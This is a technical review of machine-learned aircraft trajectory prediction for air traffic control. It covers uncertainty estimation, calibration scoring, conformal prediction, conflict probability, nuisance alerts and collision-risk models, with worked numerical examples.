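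Dividing a model's error by the error of a constant-velocity forecast on the same flights removes differences in units and speed, but the ratio still depends on the traffic. ASCENT's error of 0.49 km is 88% below that baseline, while Figuet and colleagues' model improved on it by 31% at higher altitudes over Switzerland. Most of ASCENT's test aircraft were probably flying a circuit, where a straight-line forecast is bound to fail, whereas the Swiss aircraft mostly flew straight. ASCENT also had five attempts at each forecast, and the Swiss model had one.

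Researchers must run two models on the same flights to find out which is better, and that requires working code. Prutsch and colleagues knew of a public implementation for only one of the earlier models, TrajAirNet.

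## Can a model tell how uncertain its own prediction is?

A model can estimate its own uncertainty, and in a recent test near San Francisco the estimates were close to correct for common errors. But there are too few recorded flights to confirm the estimates for the very rare errors that could lead to a collision.

### Unknown intent and too little data

Suppose a model gives an aircraft an even chance of turning left or continuing straight. If the training data contain thousands of flights through that point and half of them turned left, the uncertainty is about what the pilot or controller will do, and more recordings will not reduce it. If the data contain only four flights, two of which turned left, much of the uncertainty comes from too little data, and the true share of turns could easily be 20% or 80%.

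Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data cannot remove, while epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data or knowledge. *4D flight trajectory prediction using a hybrid Deep Learning prediction method* (2021) applies both terms to air traffic. The boundary between them depends on the model's inputs, because including the clearance removes the uncertainty about the turn. Pepper, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Model for Aircraft in Climb using Monotonic Functional Gaussian Process*, count the pilot's unknown intentions as epistemic, presumably because the pilot knows them.

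A controller can resolve uncertainty about an aircraft's intent by issuing or checking a clearance. When the model is uncertain because it has little data on an aircraft type, it is safer to use a physics-based forecast or a larger margin.

### Ensembles, Gaussian processes and samples

Each network $i$ in a deep ensemble gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), which forecasts the paths of pedestrians, combines $M$ networks with an average mean of $\bar\mu$ as follows:

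$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the average variance within the networks and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how much the networks disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

For example, two networks might each predict the time to the top of a climb with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. For a common aircraft type they predict 300 and 304 seconds, so the combined standard deviation is still about 20 seconds. For a rare type they predict 260 and 340 seconds, and the combined standard deviation rises to about 45 seconds.

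*Context-Aware Generative Models for Prediction of Aircraft Ground Tracks* (2023) used such an ensemble to predict aircraft routes, and the weather study by Hodgkin and colleagues used one for climbs. But networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. Merging their predictions into one bell curve also brings back the problem of the average path, because the curve can peak between two possible routes.

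For a new flight with inputs $x$ and past flights with inputs $X$, the variance of a Gaussian process's forecast is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)^{\top}K^{-1}k(x,X)$$

$k$ measures the similarity between two flights, and $K$ holds the similarities among the past flights plus a noise term for variation between flights with the same inputs. The first term on the right is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the reduction from similar flights. If the initial standard deviation is 60 seconds and there is one past flight and no noise, a correlation of 0.95 with that flight reduces the standard deviation to 19 seconds, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves it at almost 60.

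Pepper and colleagues trained Gaussian processes on 591 climbs by one airline's aircraft of a single type and tested them on 45 more. Their intervals for when an aircraft would reach each level were about a third narrower than those from BADA with randomly chosen masses. The paper reports the Gaussian processes' calibration error as 4.6% higher than BADA's in its text, but slightly lower in its table, at 0.188 compared with 0.192. Both table values mean that predicted and actual frequencies typically differed by about 19 percentage points, so neither method was well calibrated.

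In flow-matching and diffusion models, the spread of the sampled paths mainly reflects unknown intent. It does not indicate how much relevant data the model was trained on, so in an area with few recordings, the sampled paths can cluster tightly in the wrong place.

### Scoring a sharp but wrong forecast

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. Interval coverage is a simple check of this. Over many flights, the 95% intervals should contain the actual outcome 95% of the time. However, intervals can pass this check and still be too wide to be useful.

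The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) take both width and position into account. For an actual outcome $y$, a forecast with probability density $f$ and cumulative probability $F$ scores

$$\text{NLL} = -\log f(y) \qquad \text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Lower values are better for both. The CRPS has the same unit as the predicted quantity, and it equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single value.

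Imagine an aircraft that ends up 2 miles to the left of its straight-ahead path, and three bell-shaped forecasts of that sideways distance:

| Forecast | Centre (miles) | Standard deviation (miles) | 95% interval contains outcome | NLL | CRPS (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and right | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Wide | 0 | 2 | Yes | 2.1 | 1.20 |
| Sharp but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | No | 8.2 | 1.72 |

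The last two forecasts have the same centre, so an ordinary distance error is 2 miles for both. The likelihood separates them because the wide forecast gave the actual outcome about 450 times as much probability density as the narrow one did. If the narrow forecast were narrower still, with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, its CRPS would rise only to 1.94, but its NLL would jump to 199, and a few such forecasts can dominate an average NLL.

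### FlowATC's calibration where traffic divides

Petit and colleagues tested calibration on 2,329 passages through the 28 points where Bay Area traffic divides. For each passage, they sampled 50 predicted paths and compared their heading changes with the aircraft's actual heading change. The last column shows how much each model lowered the CRPS relative to a forecast based only on what other aircraft did at the same point.

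| Model | Parameters (millions) | In 80% interval | In 95% interval | CRPS reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowATC | 20.7 | 81% | 92% | 47% |
| FlowATC | 7.1 | 81% | 93% | 41% |
| FlowATC | 1.5 | 84% | 96% | 25% |
| CVAE | 1.5 | 74% | 84% | 25% |

For the largest FlowATC, about 190 outcomes fell outside the 95% interval, compared with about 116 expected under perfect calibration. Petit and colleagues conclude that the model's tails are slightly too narrow. Using only 50 samples may explain part of the difference. If the interval runs between the usual interpolated percentiles of those samples, it would contain only about 91% of outcomes even for a perfectly calibrated model. The CVAE's 84% is too low compared with either 95% or 91%.

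The CRPS column shows that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecast that gave every aircraft the usual mix of turns at its location would be well calibrated but would not distinguish between aircraft at the same location. The largest FlowATC beat this forecast on 82% of passages.

The result covers heading change rather than position, so a model could do well even if it predicted the right turn at the wrong moment. It also covers only the 12 days of traffic used for training.

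Larger models were not better calibrated. The table compares horizontal errors with the NLL at the end of the forecast, about two minutes ahead.

| FlowATC parameters (millions) | Single path, final error (m) | Closest of 20, final error (m) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,148 | 686 | 18.1 |
| 7.1 | 2,420 | 569 | 20.2 |
| 20.7 | 2,157 | 577 | 20.2 |

The two larger models had smaller distance errors, but the geometric mean of the probability density they assigned to the true position was roughly an eighth of the smallest model's. At about 30 seconds ahead, all three had almost the same NLL. The reported standard errors imply that the larger models' NLL at two minutes also varied at least twice as much between windows as the smallest model's. This suggests that a few sharp but wrong forecasts caused much of the deterioration, though confirming this would require the median NLL.

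The NLL also showed that the CVAE's predicted spread did not grow enough to match its errors, although its single paths were accurate beyond about 200 seconds. At six minutes its NLL had risen to about 60, while the smallest FlowATC's stayed near 20.

At higher altitudes, Figuet and colleagues found the opposite fault, with forecasts of horizontal position spread too widely. They ranked each true position among 256 sampled ones. In a calibrated model every rank is equally likely, but the true horizontal position fell near the middle too often. The altitude forecasts were better calibrated. They blame the horizontal miscalibration on the difficulty of inferring turns from recent movement. The extra turns in their training data may also have contributed. Overly wide forecasts can cause more nuisance alerts.

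### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction adds a region of known average coverage to any predictor, without assuming that its errors follow a bell curve. For a 95% region at one look-ahead time:

1. Engineers train the predictor on one set of flights.
2. They run it on $n$ other flights, the calibration set, and record the distance error for each.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number $k=\lceil (n+1)\times 0.95\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
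4. For a new flight, they draw a circle with that error as its radius around the predicted position.

With 99 calibration flights, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2.1 miles, every circle has a radius of 2.1 miles. The method works because, when the new flight's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 95 of them it is no larger than 2.1 miles.

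*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds regions around predicted paths that are meant to contain the true path. Covering a whole path is harder than covering one point. If the allowed 5% chance of a miss is split equally among 12 points, each point needs a region with about 99.6% coverage.

A circle of fixed size is too large for steady flights and too small for difficult ones. Engineers can instead divide each error by the model's estimate of its spread, so the region grows with that estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a conformal step brought the coverage of two such estimates for road vehicles close to the 95% target.

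### Why the guarantee is only an average

Suppose 90% of flights go straight and 10% turn. If the circles contain 99.5% of the straight flights but only 54.5% of the turning ones, overall coverage is exactly 95%. *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification* (Ernez, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial remedy, which is to calibrate each category separately. This works for aircraft type, which the system knows in advance, but not for a turn the pilot has yet to make.

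The proof also requires the flights to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new runway layout or a change of season breaks this assumption. The average error of the Madrid arrival-time model was 24% larger in the month after its training period. If errors followed a bell curve and all grew by that much, an interval designed to contain 95% of outcomes would contain only about 89%.

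Consecutive samples from one flight also break the assumption, because overlapping windows add little new information. In live use, misses often occur in succession, because a forecast that is wrong now will probably still be wrong four seconds later. Some of the 5% of misses may therefore come from one aircraft that stays outside its predicted region throughout a turn.

Adaptive methods widen the prediction intervals after misses and narrow them after successes. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* (Simons, 2026) tested this on about two years of traffic-flow data from the Dutch air traffic control provider LVNL. Coverage stayed closer to the 90% target with adaptive intervals than with fixed calibration. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction Intervals Over Trajectory Ensembles* (Li, 2025) applies a similar idea to sampled paths. Adapting after a miss is reasonable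 when planning demand hours ahead, but it can't help the aircraft whose forecast has just missed.

Other aviation uses are further from separation:

- *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) predicts controllers' workload. In the example it shows for one participant, the 95% sets missed the actual workload at several points.
- Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarge the box that a camera system draws around a runway so that it usually contains the whole runway. They list the work by Ernez and colleagues as an application to air traffic control.
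- Ernez and colleagues actually studied speech recognition, and they tested it on LibriSpeech, a collection of ordinary English recordings rather than air traffic radio. To keep the word error rate below 2% with 80% confidence, their method needed an average of 29 candidate sentences per recording, far too many for a controller to read.

### Errors too rare to measure

Checking that 95% of errors fall within a predicted range does not measure how large the other 5% are. Suppose a model's sideways errors follow a bell curve with 95% of them within 1 mile, except that one aircraft in 1,000 turns unexpectedly and ends up 4 miles to the side of its predicted position. Coverage within 1 mile is still 94.9%, but the bell curve alone would put the chance of a 4-mile error at less than one in 100 trillion instead of one in 1,000.

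Sampling can also miss the turn, because 50 sampled paths have only a 5% chance of including it even if the model gives it the correct probability. Figuet and colleagues used 100 sampled paths per aircraft to estimate a 0.36% probability of collision in one recorded encounter, and they caution that such estimates depend on good calibration.

Rare errors matter because a live system makes so many forecasts. With 1,000 aircraft and an update every four seconds, it makes 21.6 million a day, so a one-in-a-million error would occur about 22 times a day. Many of these errors would come from the same few events, and most would occur with no other aircraft nearby, but a safety case has to account for those that occur near other aircraft.

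Conformal prediction can cover rare errors only with a very large calibration set. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) states the condition, which is that $k$ cannot exceed the number of calibration flights. This gives the following minimum sizes:

| Allowed miss rate | Calibration flights needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
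| 0.1% | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

If the set is the minimum size, the radius equals its largest error, so a single faulty position report could determine it. The flights would also have to be exchangeable, but routes, weather and aircraft types change long before anyone could collect a million comparable examples. FlowATC's test set has 63,016 windows. Even if all were independent and none contained a certain kind of error, that error's true rate could still be as high as one in 21,000, at 95% confidence.

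Calibrating only on dangerous cases needs less data. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated an aircraft manoeuvre with varying aircraft characteristics until they had 50 runs that exceeded a safety limit. They set an alert threshold to cap the miss rate, which is the share of such runs that the system fails to flag a quarter of a second ahead. In further simulations, the miss rate stayed under the cap. With 50 unsafe runs, however, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%, and the guarantee holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones.

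## When does prediction error put separation between aircraft at risk?

A prediction error puts separation at risk when it exceeds the margin between the predicted distance and the separation minimum, and nobody corrects it in time. A two-mile error is harmless if two aircraft are predicted to pass 15 miles apart, but it can cause a loss of separation if they are predicted to pass 6 miles apart. Rare large errors therefore matter more than the average error.

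### The probability of losing separation

When two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, each at a constant velocity, the second moves along a straight line as seen from the first. This line is called the relative path, and its shortest distance from the first aircraft is the miss distance. An error along the relative path changes only when the aircraft pass each other, while an error across it changes the miss distance.

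Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, used this geometry to calculate the probability that two aircraft lose separation. They assumed that prediction errors follow a bell curve, which roughly matched an earlier analysis of live traffic. Let $d$ be the predicted miss distance, $s$ the separation minimum and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error in relative position, measured across the relative path. The aircraft lose separation if the actual miss distance lies between $-s$ and $s$, where a negative value means that they pass on the other side of each other. The probability is

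$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-s-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the two aircraft have independent errors across the relative path, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then $\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$.

Suppose two aircraft are predicted to pass 7 nautical miles apart, the minimum separation is 5 miles, and the prediction error for each aircraft has a standard deviation of 0.8 miles. The relative error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2}$, or 1.13 miles, so the 2-mile margin is 1.77 standard deviations and the chance of losing separation is about 4%. Halving both errors doubles the margin to 3.54 standard deviations and reduces that chance to about 0.02%.

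Errors grow with look-ahead time. Paielli and Erzberger give a typical along-track error of 0.25 miles per minute in cruise, mostly from wind, and a cross-track error that stays at about 1 mile because the autopilot corrects it. For two aircraft that cross at right angles at 480 knots, these values give the following probabilities of losing the 5-mile minimum:

| Minutes ahead | Relative error (NM) | Predicted miss 0 NM | Predicted miss 7 NM | Predicted miss 10 NM |
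|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | >99.9% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 2.2 | 97% | 19% | 1% |
| 12 | 3.2 | 89% | 26% | 6% |
| 16 | 4.1 | 77% | 31% | 11% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 67% | 34% | 16% |

A forecast four minutes ahead clearly distinguishes a collision course from a safe pass. At 20 minutes, two aircraft on a predicted collision course still have a one-in-three chance of staying separated, and two predicted to pass 10 miles apart have a one-in-six chance of losing separation.

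Paielli and Erzberger checked their calculation against simulations of 72 encounters, with a million random cases for each, and the largest difference was 1.8 percentage points. The simulations drew their errors from the same kind of bell curve that the calculation assumes, so they confirm the mathematics but don't test whether real errors follow such a curve. The formula also assumes constant velocity near the point of closest approach, so it fails if one aircraft is about to turn. For two level aircraft at different altitudes, a second factor gives the probability that the vertical distance is also too small. If either aircraft is climbing or descending, the calculation needs numerical integration.

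### How shared wind changes the answer

If the wind is stronger than forecast, it affects both aircraft. When their tracks are nearly parallel, it moves both ahead of their predicted positions by similar amounts, and most of the error cancels out. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two errors, the relative error becomes

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

If wind causes all of the along-track error, and the wind error is the same at both aircraft and equally likely to point in any direction, then the correlation between their along-track errors is the cosine of the angle between their tracks. In the table, each aircraft's error across the relative path stays at 0.8 miles and only the correlation changes.

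| Crossing angle | Correlation | Loss of separation, predicted miss 7 NM | Loss of separation, predicted miss 3 NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.00007% | >99.99% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 90° | 0 | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| 120° | −0.5 | 7.4% | 92.6% |

At small crossing angles, ignoring the shared wind makes a safe pass look riskier than it is and a real conflict look less certain. The effect can be large over long look-ahead times. For two aircraft on a collision course at 30 degrees, the typical prediction errors reported by Paielli and Erzberger give a conflict probability at 20 minutes of 54% if the errors are independent and 95% with the correlation in the table. Beyond 90 degrees, shared wind makes the miss distance less certain because it pushes the aircraft in opposite directions across the relative path.

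Paielli and Erzberger left this correlation out of their examples, though they noted that it would change the results considerably for small angles. Because real wind errors also vary from place to place, *Aircraft conflict prediction in presence of a spatially correlated wind field* (Prandini, 2005) uses a model in which the correlation strengthens as the aircraft get closer.

### Probabilities from sampled paths

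When a learned predictor generates many possible paths for each aircraft, software can estimate conflict risk without assuming a bell curve. It pairs every sampled path of one aircraft with every sampled path of the other, then calculates the share of pairs that lose separation. With 50 paths per aircraft, there are 2,500 pairs. Petit and colleagues suggest using FlowATC's samples to estimate conflict risk, but they have not tested this.

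Pairing the samples at random treats the two aircraft as independent. Suppose a controller is about to turn exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be chosen. A predictor that handles the aircraft separately gives each a 50% chance of turning, so neither aircraft turns in a quarter of the pairs. That outcome is impossible here, so an alert based on it would be a nuisance alert.

Counting samples also gives imprecise estimates of small probabilities. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues, 2024), 300 wind forecasts produced 300 pairs of flight paths near the Canary Islands, about 22 minutes ahead. Two pairs came within 5 miles, which gives an estimated conflict probability of 0.67%. If the forecasts were independent, the true value could be from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

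A smoothed probability distribution gave 2.6% for the same encounter, and de la Mota and colleagues regard anything above 1% as high risk. A simpler test, which checks whether the mean distance minus two standard deviations falls below 5 miles, found no conflict, even when three standard deviations were used. De la Mota and colleagues conclude that counting underestimates the risk, but they had no record of what really happened to compare with. Smoothing spreads some probability beyond the calculated distances, so it could have overestimated the risk.

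### How an error becomes a hazard

A **missed alert** can occur even if the forecast probability is correct. A conflict detector that alerts only above a 10% probability gives no warning for the pair in the first example, which has a 4% chance of losing separation. Out of 1,000 such encounters, about 40 would lose separation without a warning from that detector. A learned predictor can also cause missed alerts if it was trained on conflicts that controllers resolved, because it may predict the resolution instead of the conflict.

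A **late alert** happens when the forecast becomes correct too late for people to use it. Suppose two aircraft crossing at right angles at 480 knots will miss each other by 3 miles, and a controller wants to increase the gap to 7 miles by turning one behind the other. Ten minutes before they pass, a turn of about 4 degrees is enough. Two minutes before, the turn has to be about 21 degrees, not counting the time to give the instruction and make the turn. Tang reports in *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* that controllers advising NASA put the time needed to respond near an airport at about 40 seconds. An aircraft at 480 knots covers more than 5 miles in that time.

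**Nuisance alerts** can lead controllers to ignore a real warning, and they distract from other traffic. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, report that US controllers generally found the number of nuisance alerts unacceptable from the en-route conflict probe, software that searches predicted trajectories for conflicts. At the time, its alerts appeared only on the planning controller's display, and the FAA worried that they would be too distracting for the controller who talks to the pilots.

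The fourth hazard is an **avoiding manoeuvre that creates a new conflict**. Both turns in the example above take the aircraft about 5 miles from its planned track by the time it passes the other aircraft. If a third aircraft was due to pass 7 miles away on that side, the turn could leave only 2 miles between them. Software can check for this, but it uses the same uncertain forecasts.

The manoeuvre may also fail to resolve the original conflict. With the errors in the first table, reducing the remaining probability of a conflict to 1% takes a planned miss distance of 8.3 miles four minutes ahead, 12.4 miles at 12 minutes and almost 17 miles at 20 minutes. Paielli and Erzberger describe a trade-off in which an early manoeuvre is gentler and adds less distance, but is more likely to be unnecessary or to need correction. They did not aim for a remaining probability of zero, because that would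 make flights very inefficient and controllers could still resolve the remaining conflicts.

### Why most alerts can be nuisance alerts

Conflicts are rare compared with safe encounters, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly nuisance alerts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pairs of aircraft is on course for a loss of separation. A detector finds 99% of these conflicts and gives a false alarm for only 1% of the other pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs:

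| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs in conflict | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 pairs not in conflict | 999 | 98,901 |

There are about ten nuisance alerts for every real one, so only 9% of alerts are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to reach one nuisance alert per real alert. Detecting the 1% of conflicts that are missed would hardly change the ratio.

Many nuisance alerts come from aircraft pairs that only just stay separated. Rozen (2001), in *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)*, explains that a probe that reliably reports conflicts just inside 5 miles will also report many pairs that pass just outside. A detector whose forecast is uncertain by a mile cannot distinguish a 4.9-mile miss from a 5.1-mile one. Some controllers may want to know about both, so some alerts counted as nuisances may still be useful.

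URET, an early US conflict probe, alerted controllers to likely conflicts immediately but delayed alerts for unlikely ones to see whether newer forecasts still predicted them. This cut nuisance alerts by about a third but shortened the warning for unlikely conflicts that turned out to be real.

### Measured alert rates

Because controllers resolve most real conflicts, researchers often test conflict probes on recorded flights that they have shifted in time.

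In *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee tested a probe that used the constant-velocity baseline. Their data covered almost eight hours of traffic around Indianapolis from May 1999, with 546 conflicts. For each look-ahead time, they counted the conflicts the probe missed and the predicted conflicts that never happened.

The missed-alert and nuisance-alert rates both rose steeply over the first five minutes, and the nuisance-alert rate was higher throughout. More than half of the conflicts and close encounters came shortly after a change of route or altitude, which the baseline cannot predict. At longer look-ahead times, errors in measured speed and direction became more important than missing flight plans. A wider distance threshold would have reduced missed alerts but added nuisance alerts.

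Some conflicts also could not be predicted early because one of the aircraft was not yet on the recording. Only 70 of the 546 conflicts could have been predicted 20 minutes ahead, compared with 472 one minute ahead.

Rein and colleagues analysed tests of the conflict probe in the FAA's current en-route system, which also uses flight plans and checks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tests covered about 17,000 encounters near Washington and 11,000 near Chicago, again with shifted flights. Almost every conflict eventually triggered an alert, so late alerts counted as missed. Tang studied two systems for the airspace around airports. Conflict Alert, which is in operational use, looks 40 seconds ahead. T-TSAFE, a NASA prototype, uses published routes and altitude restrictions but no machine learning.

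| System and traffic | Look-ahead time | Missed or late | Nuisance alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| En-route probe, Washington | up to 20 min | 8% | 90% |
| En-route probe, Washington, best settings | up to 20 min | 9% | 80% |
| En-route probe, Chicago | up to 20 min | 6% | 88% |
| En-route probe, Chicago, improved settings | up to 20 min | 1% | 76% |
| Conflict Alert, one day at Dallas/Fort Worth | 40 s | not measured | 85% |
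| T-TSAFE, simulated Los Angeles traffic | 120 s | 20% with under 10 s warning | 8% |

Each Washington figure is the best from several test runs, so a single run may not have achieved both. The en-route probe's results illustrate the base-rate problem. The probe gave a false alarm for only 8% of the Washington encounters without a conflict, yet nine out of ten alerts were nuisance alerts. These figures imply that only about 1% of the encounters were conflicts.

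Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how accuracy is defined. With the best settings, the Washington probe was right in 96% of all encounters, but in only 19% when the cases in which it correctly gave no alert are excluded. The 96% figure includes many pairs of aircraft that passed up to 25 miles apart, a distance that would not concern a controller.

The nuisance-alert rates of 8% for T-TSAFE and 85% for Conflict Alert come from different traffic. T-TSAFE's simulation included many conflicts that the researchers had created on purpose, and a higher share of real conflicts lowers the share of nuisance alerts. Tang also ran T-TSAFE on the real Dallas traffic, where it gave 44 alerts involving the main airports. He classified 8 as false and another 16 as alerts that would have disappeared if the system had known the aircraft's clearances or current plans. Nuisance alerts therefore made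 up 55% of alerts with the available information, and would have made up 29% with complete information. The prototype still has a clear advantage over Conflict Alert, but a much smaller one than the 8% and 85% figures suggest.

Flight intent accounts for most of that advantage. When Tang made T-TSAFE extrapolate the current velocity instead, the number of alerts at Dallas rose from 44 to 379. Many aircraft there turn onto final approach or level off at a published altitude, but a straight-line forecast shows them continuing through the next aircraft's path.

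Shortening the look-ahead time is another way to reduce nuisance alerts. The FAA studied this for Conflict Alert in an eight-week simulation with controllers, described in its *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*. An earlier field study had suggested that a look-ahead time of 30 or 35 seconds might be enough. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) found that every version of short-term conflict alert it examined gave some unnecessary alerts. Versions designed mainly to prevent collisions gave far fewer alerts in mild encounters than versions that also protected separation, but alert rates in the most severe encounters were similar.

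Developers of the learned predictors described earlier report position errors, and sometimes calibration, but not how many conflicts a detector using the forecasts would miss at each look-ahead time. Running FlowATC or a similar model on time-shifted traffic would be a practical way to measure this. Because the aircraft in such a test would not react to each other, it would be better suited to models that predict each aircraft separately than to models that predict how aircraft respond to one another.

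### From loss of separation to collision

Most losses of separation do not end in a collision, so safety regulators also estimate collision risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, defines this risk as the expected number of mid-air accidents due to loss of planned separation in a given airspace over a given number of flight hours.

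The best-known method is the Reich model, which dates from the 1960s. ICAO used it to set separation minima over the North Atlantic, where aircraft flew parallel routes out of radar range. The model treats each aircraft as a box of length $\lambda_x$, width $\lambda_y$ and height $\lambda_z$. Two equal boxes collide when they overlap in all three directions at once. Let $P_x$, $P_y$ and $P_z$ be the share of time that the aircraft overlap in each direction, and $v_x$, $v_y$ and $v_z$ their average relative speeds when they do. If the three directions are independent, the collision rate for one pair is

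$$N = P_x P_y P_z\left(\frac{v_x}{2\lambda_x}+\frac{v_y}{2\lambda_y}+\frac{v_z}{2\lambda_z}\right)$$

An overlap along the track lasts $2\lambda_x/v_x$ on average, so the aircraft draw level $P_x v_x/2\lambda_x$ times per hour. Multiplying by $P_y P_z$ gives the number of times per hour that they are also at the same sideways position and altitude. The other two terms cover collisions that begin with a sideways or vertical movement.

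ICAO compares the result with a target level of safety, the highest accident rate it accepts. The usual target is $5\times10^{-9}$ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million flight hours, for each direction of separation. A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents.

Suppose an airliner meets one oncoming aircraft per hour on the same route, 1,000 feet above or below it. For head-on traffic, the first term in the brackets is by far the largest, so the accident rate is roughly $P_y P_z$ per flight hour. If both aircraft are 0.033 miles (200 feet) wide and their relative sideways error is 0.1 miles, then $P_y$ is about 26%. To meet the target, the probability $P_z$ that they are at the same altitude can be at most about 2 in 100 million.

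If the sideways error were 1 mile instead, $P_y$ would be 2.6%, and the same altitude error would be ten times less likely to cause a collision. More precise navigation along a shared route can therefore increase the collision risk if vertical separation fails. Some airlines reduce this risk by flying slightly to one side of the route.

Regulators calculate collision risk before they change a separation minimum. *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, assessed a plan to reduce the vertical separation minimum in that region. One of its two safety objectives covered technical risk, which comes from errors in measuring and holding altitude.

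Adding up the risk over many flights works well for simple route systems, but *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* points out that it does not explain what happened in an individual encounter. The basic Reich model also leaves out controller intervention, so it can show whether a route system is safe if everyone follows the plan with normal errors, but not whether a controller using a particular forecast will notice a conflict in time.

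### Why a mean error cannot be a safety threshold

Two predictors with the same mean error can carry very different risks, so a mean error below some threshold, such as one mile, is not enough to show that a predictor is safe. Suppose predictor A always has the relative error of 1.13 miles from the first example. Predictor B has the same mean error, but its relative error is 0.5 miles nine times out of ten and 6.8 miles one time in ten, when an aircraft does something unexpected. The table compares them for aircraft at the same altitude, assuming that nobody intervenes.

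| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error across the relative path | 0.90 NM | 0.90 NM |
| Loss of separation, predicted miss 7 NM | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Loss of separation, predicted miss 12 NM | 1 in 3 billion | 1.5% |
| Collision, predicted miss 7 NM | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 4,400 |

B has the same mean error as A and a slightly lower chance of losing separation at 7 miles, but its chance of a collision is about two million times higher. In nearly all of A's losses of separation, the aircraft pass just under 5 miles apart. B's large errors can put the aircraft almost any distance apart, including zero. If engineers fitted the bell-curve formula to the mean error, it would give nearly the same conflict probability for both at 7 miles and would miss B's risk at 12 miles entirely.

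The acceptable error also depends on the **margin**. If the chance of losing separation must stay below 1%, the relative error can be at most the margin divided by 2.33. For aircraft predicted to pass 7 miles apart with a 5-mile minimum, the limit is 0.86 miles, or 0.61 miles for each aircraft if the errors are independent. For two arrivals planned 3.5 miles apart with a 3-mile minimum, the limit is only 0.15 miles for each aircraft. A predictor that just meets the limit for the first pair would have about four times the error allowed for the second.

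The timing of a prediction error matters because each new position report can correct the forecast. A ten-mile error an hour before landing does not threaten separation if the system corrects it 50 minutes before the aircraft comes close to another. A one-mile error that appears 20 seconds before a loss of separation leaves too little time to act. Predictors should therefore be tested on how early their forecasts become correct and stay correct, as well as on their error at a fixed look-ahead time.

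The remaining protections determine how many uncorrected errors become accidents. Two independent systems that each miss 1 conflict in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000. If both use the same predictor, one wrong forecast can make both miss the same conflict, and together they may still miss 1 in 100. Airborne collision avoidance computes its own forecast, so it can still work when the ground system's forecast is wrong.

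An error is therefore unsafe if it hides a loss of separation, it is not corrected in time to act, and the other protections also fail. Safety depends on how often all three happen together. Suppose an aircraft has one encounter per flight hour with a predicted miss distance of 7 miles, and the system uses predictor B. If 1 in 100 of its dangerous errors remains uncorrected and the other protections fail in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the accident rate is about $2.3\times10^{-9}$ per flight hour, just under half of ICAO's target. If the other protections rely partly on the same forecast and fail in 1 in 100 of those cases instead, the rate is $2.3\times10^{-8}$, almost five times the target, even though the mean prediction error is still 0.90 miles.

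## How much prediction error can uncrewed aircraft tolerate?

If a small drone flying head-on towards a light aeroplane turns away 3 km before they meet, it can tolerate a sideways error of about 115 metres in the aeroplane's predicted path. A slower drone or a shorter sensor range would reduce this tolerance. Neither the proposed US rule nor Europe's regulation sets one general limit in metres.

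### Sharing plans before take-off

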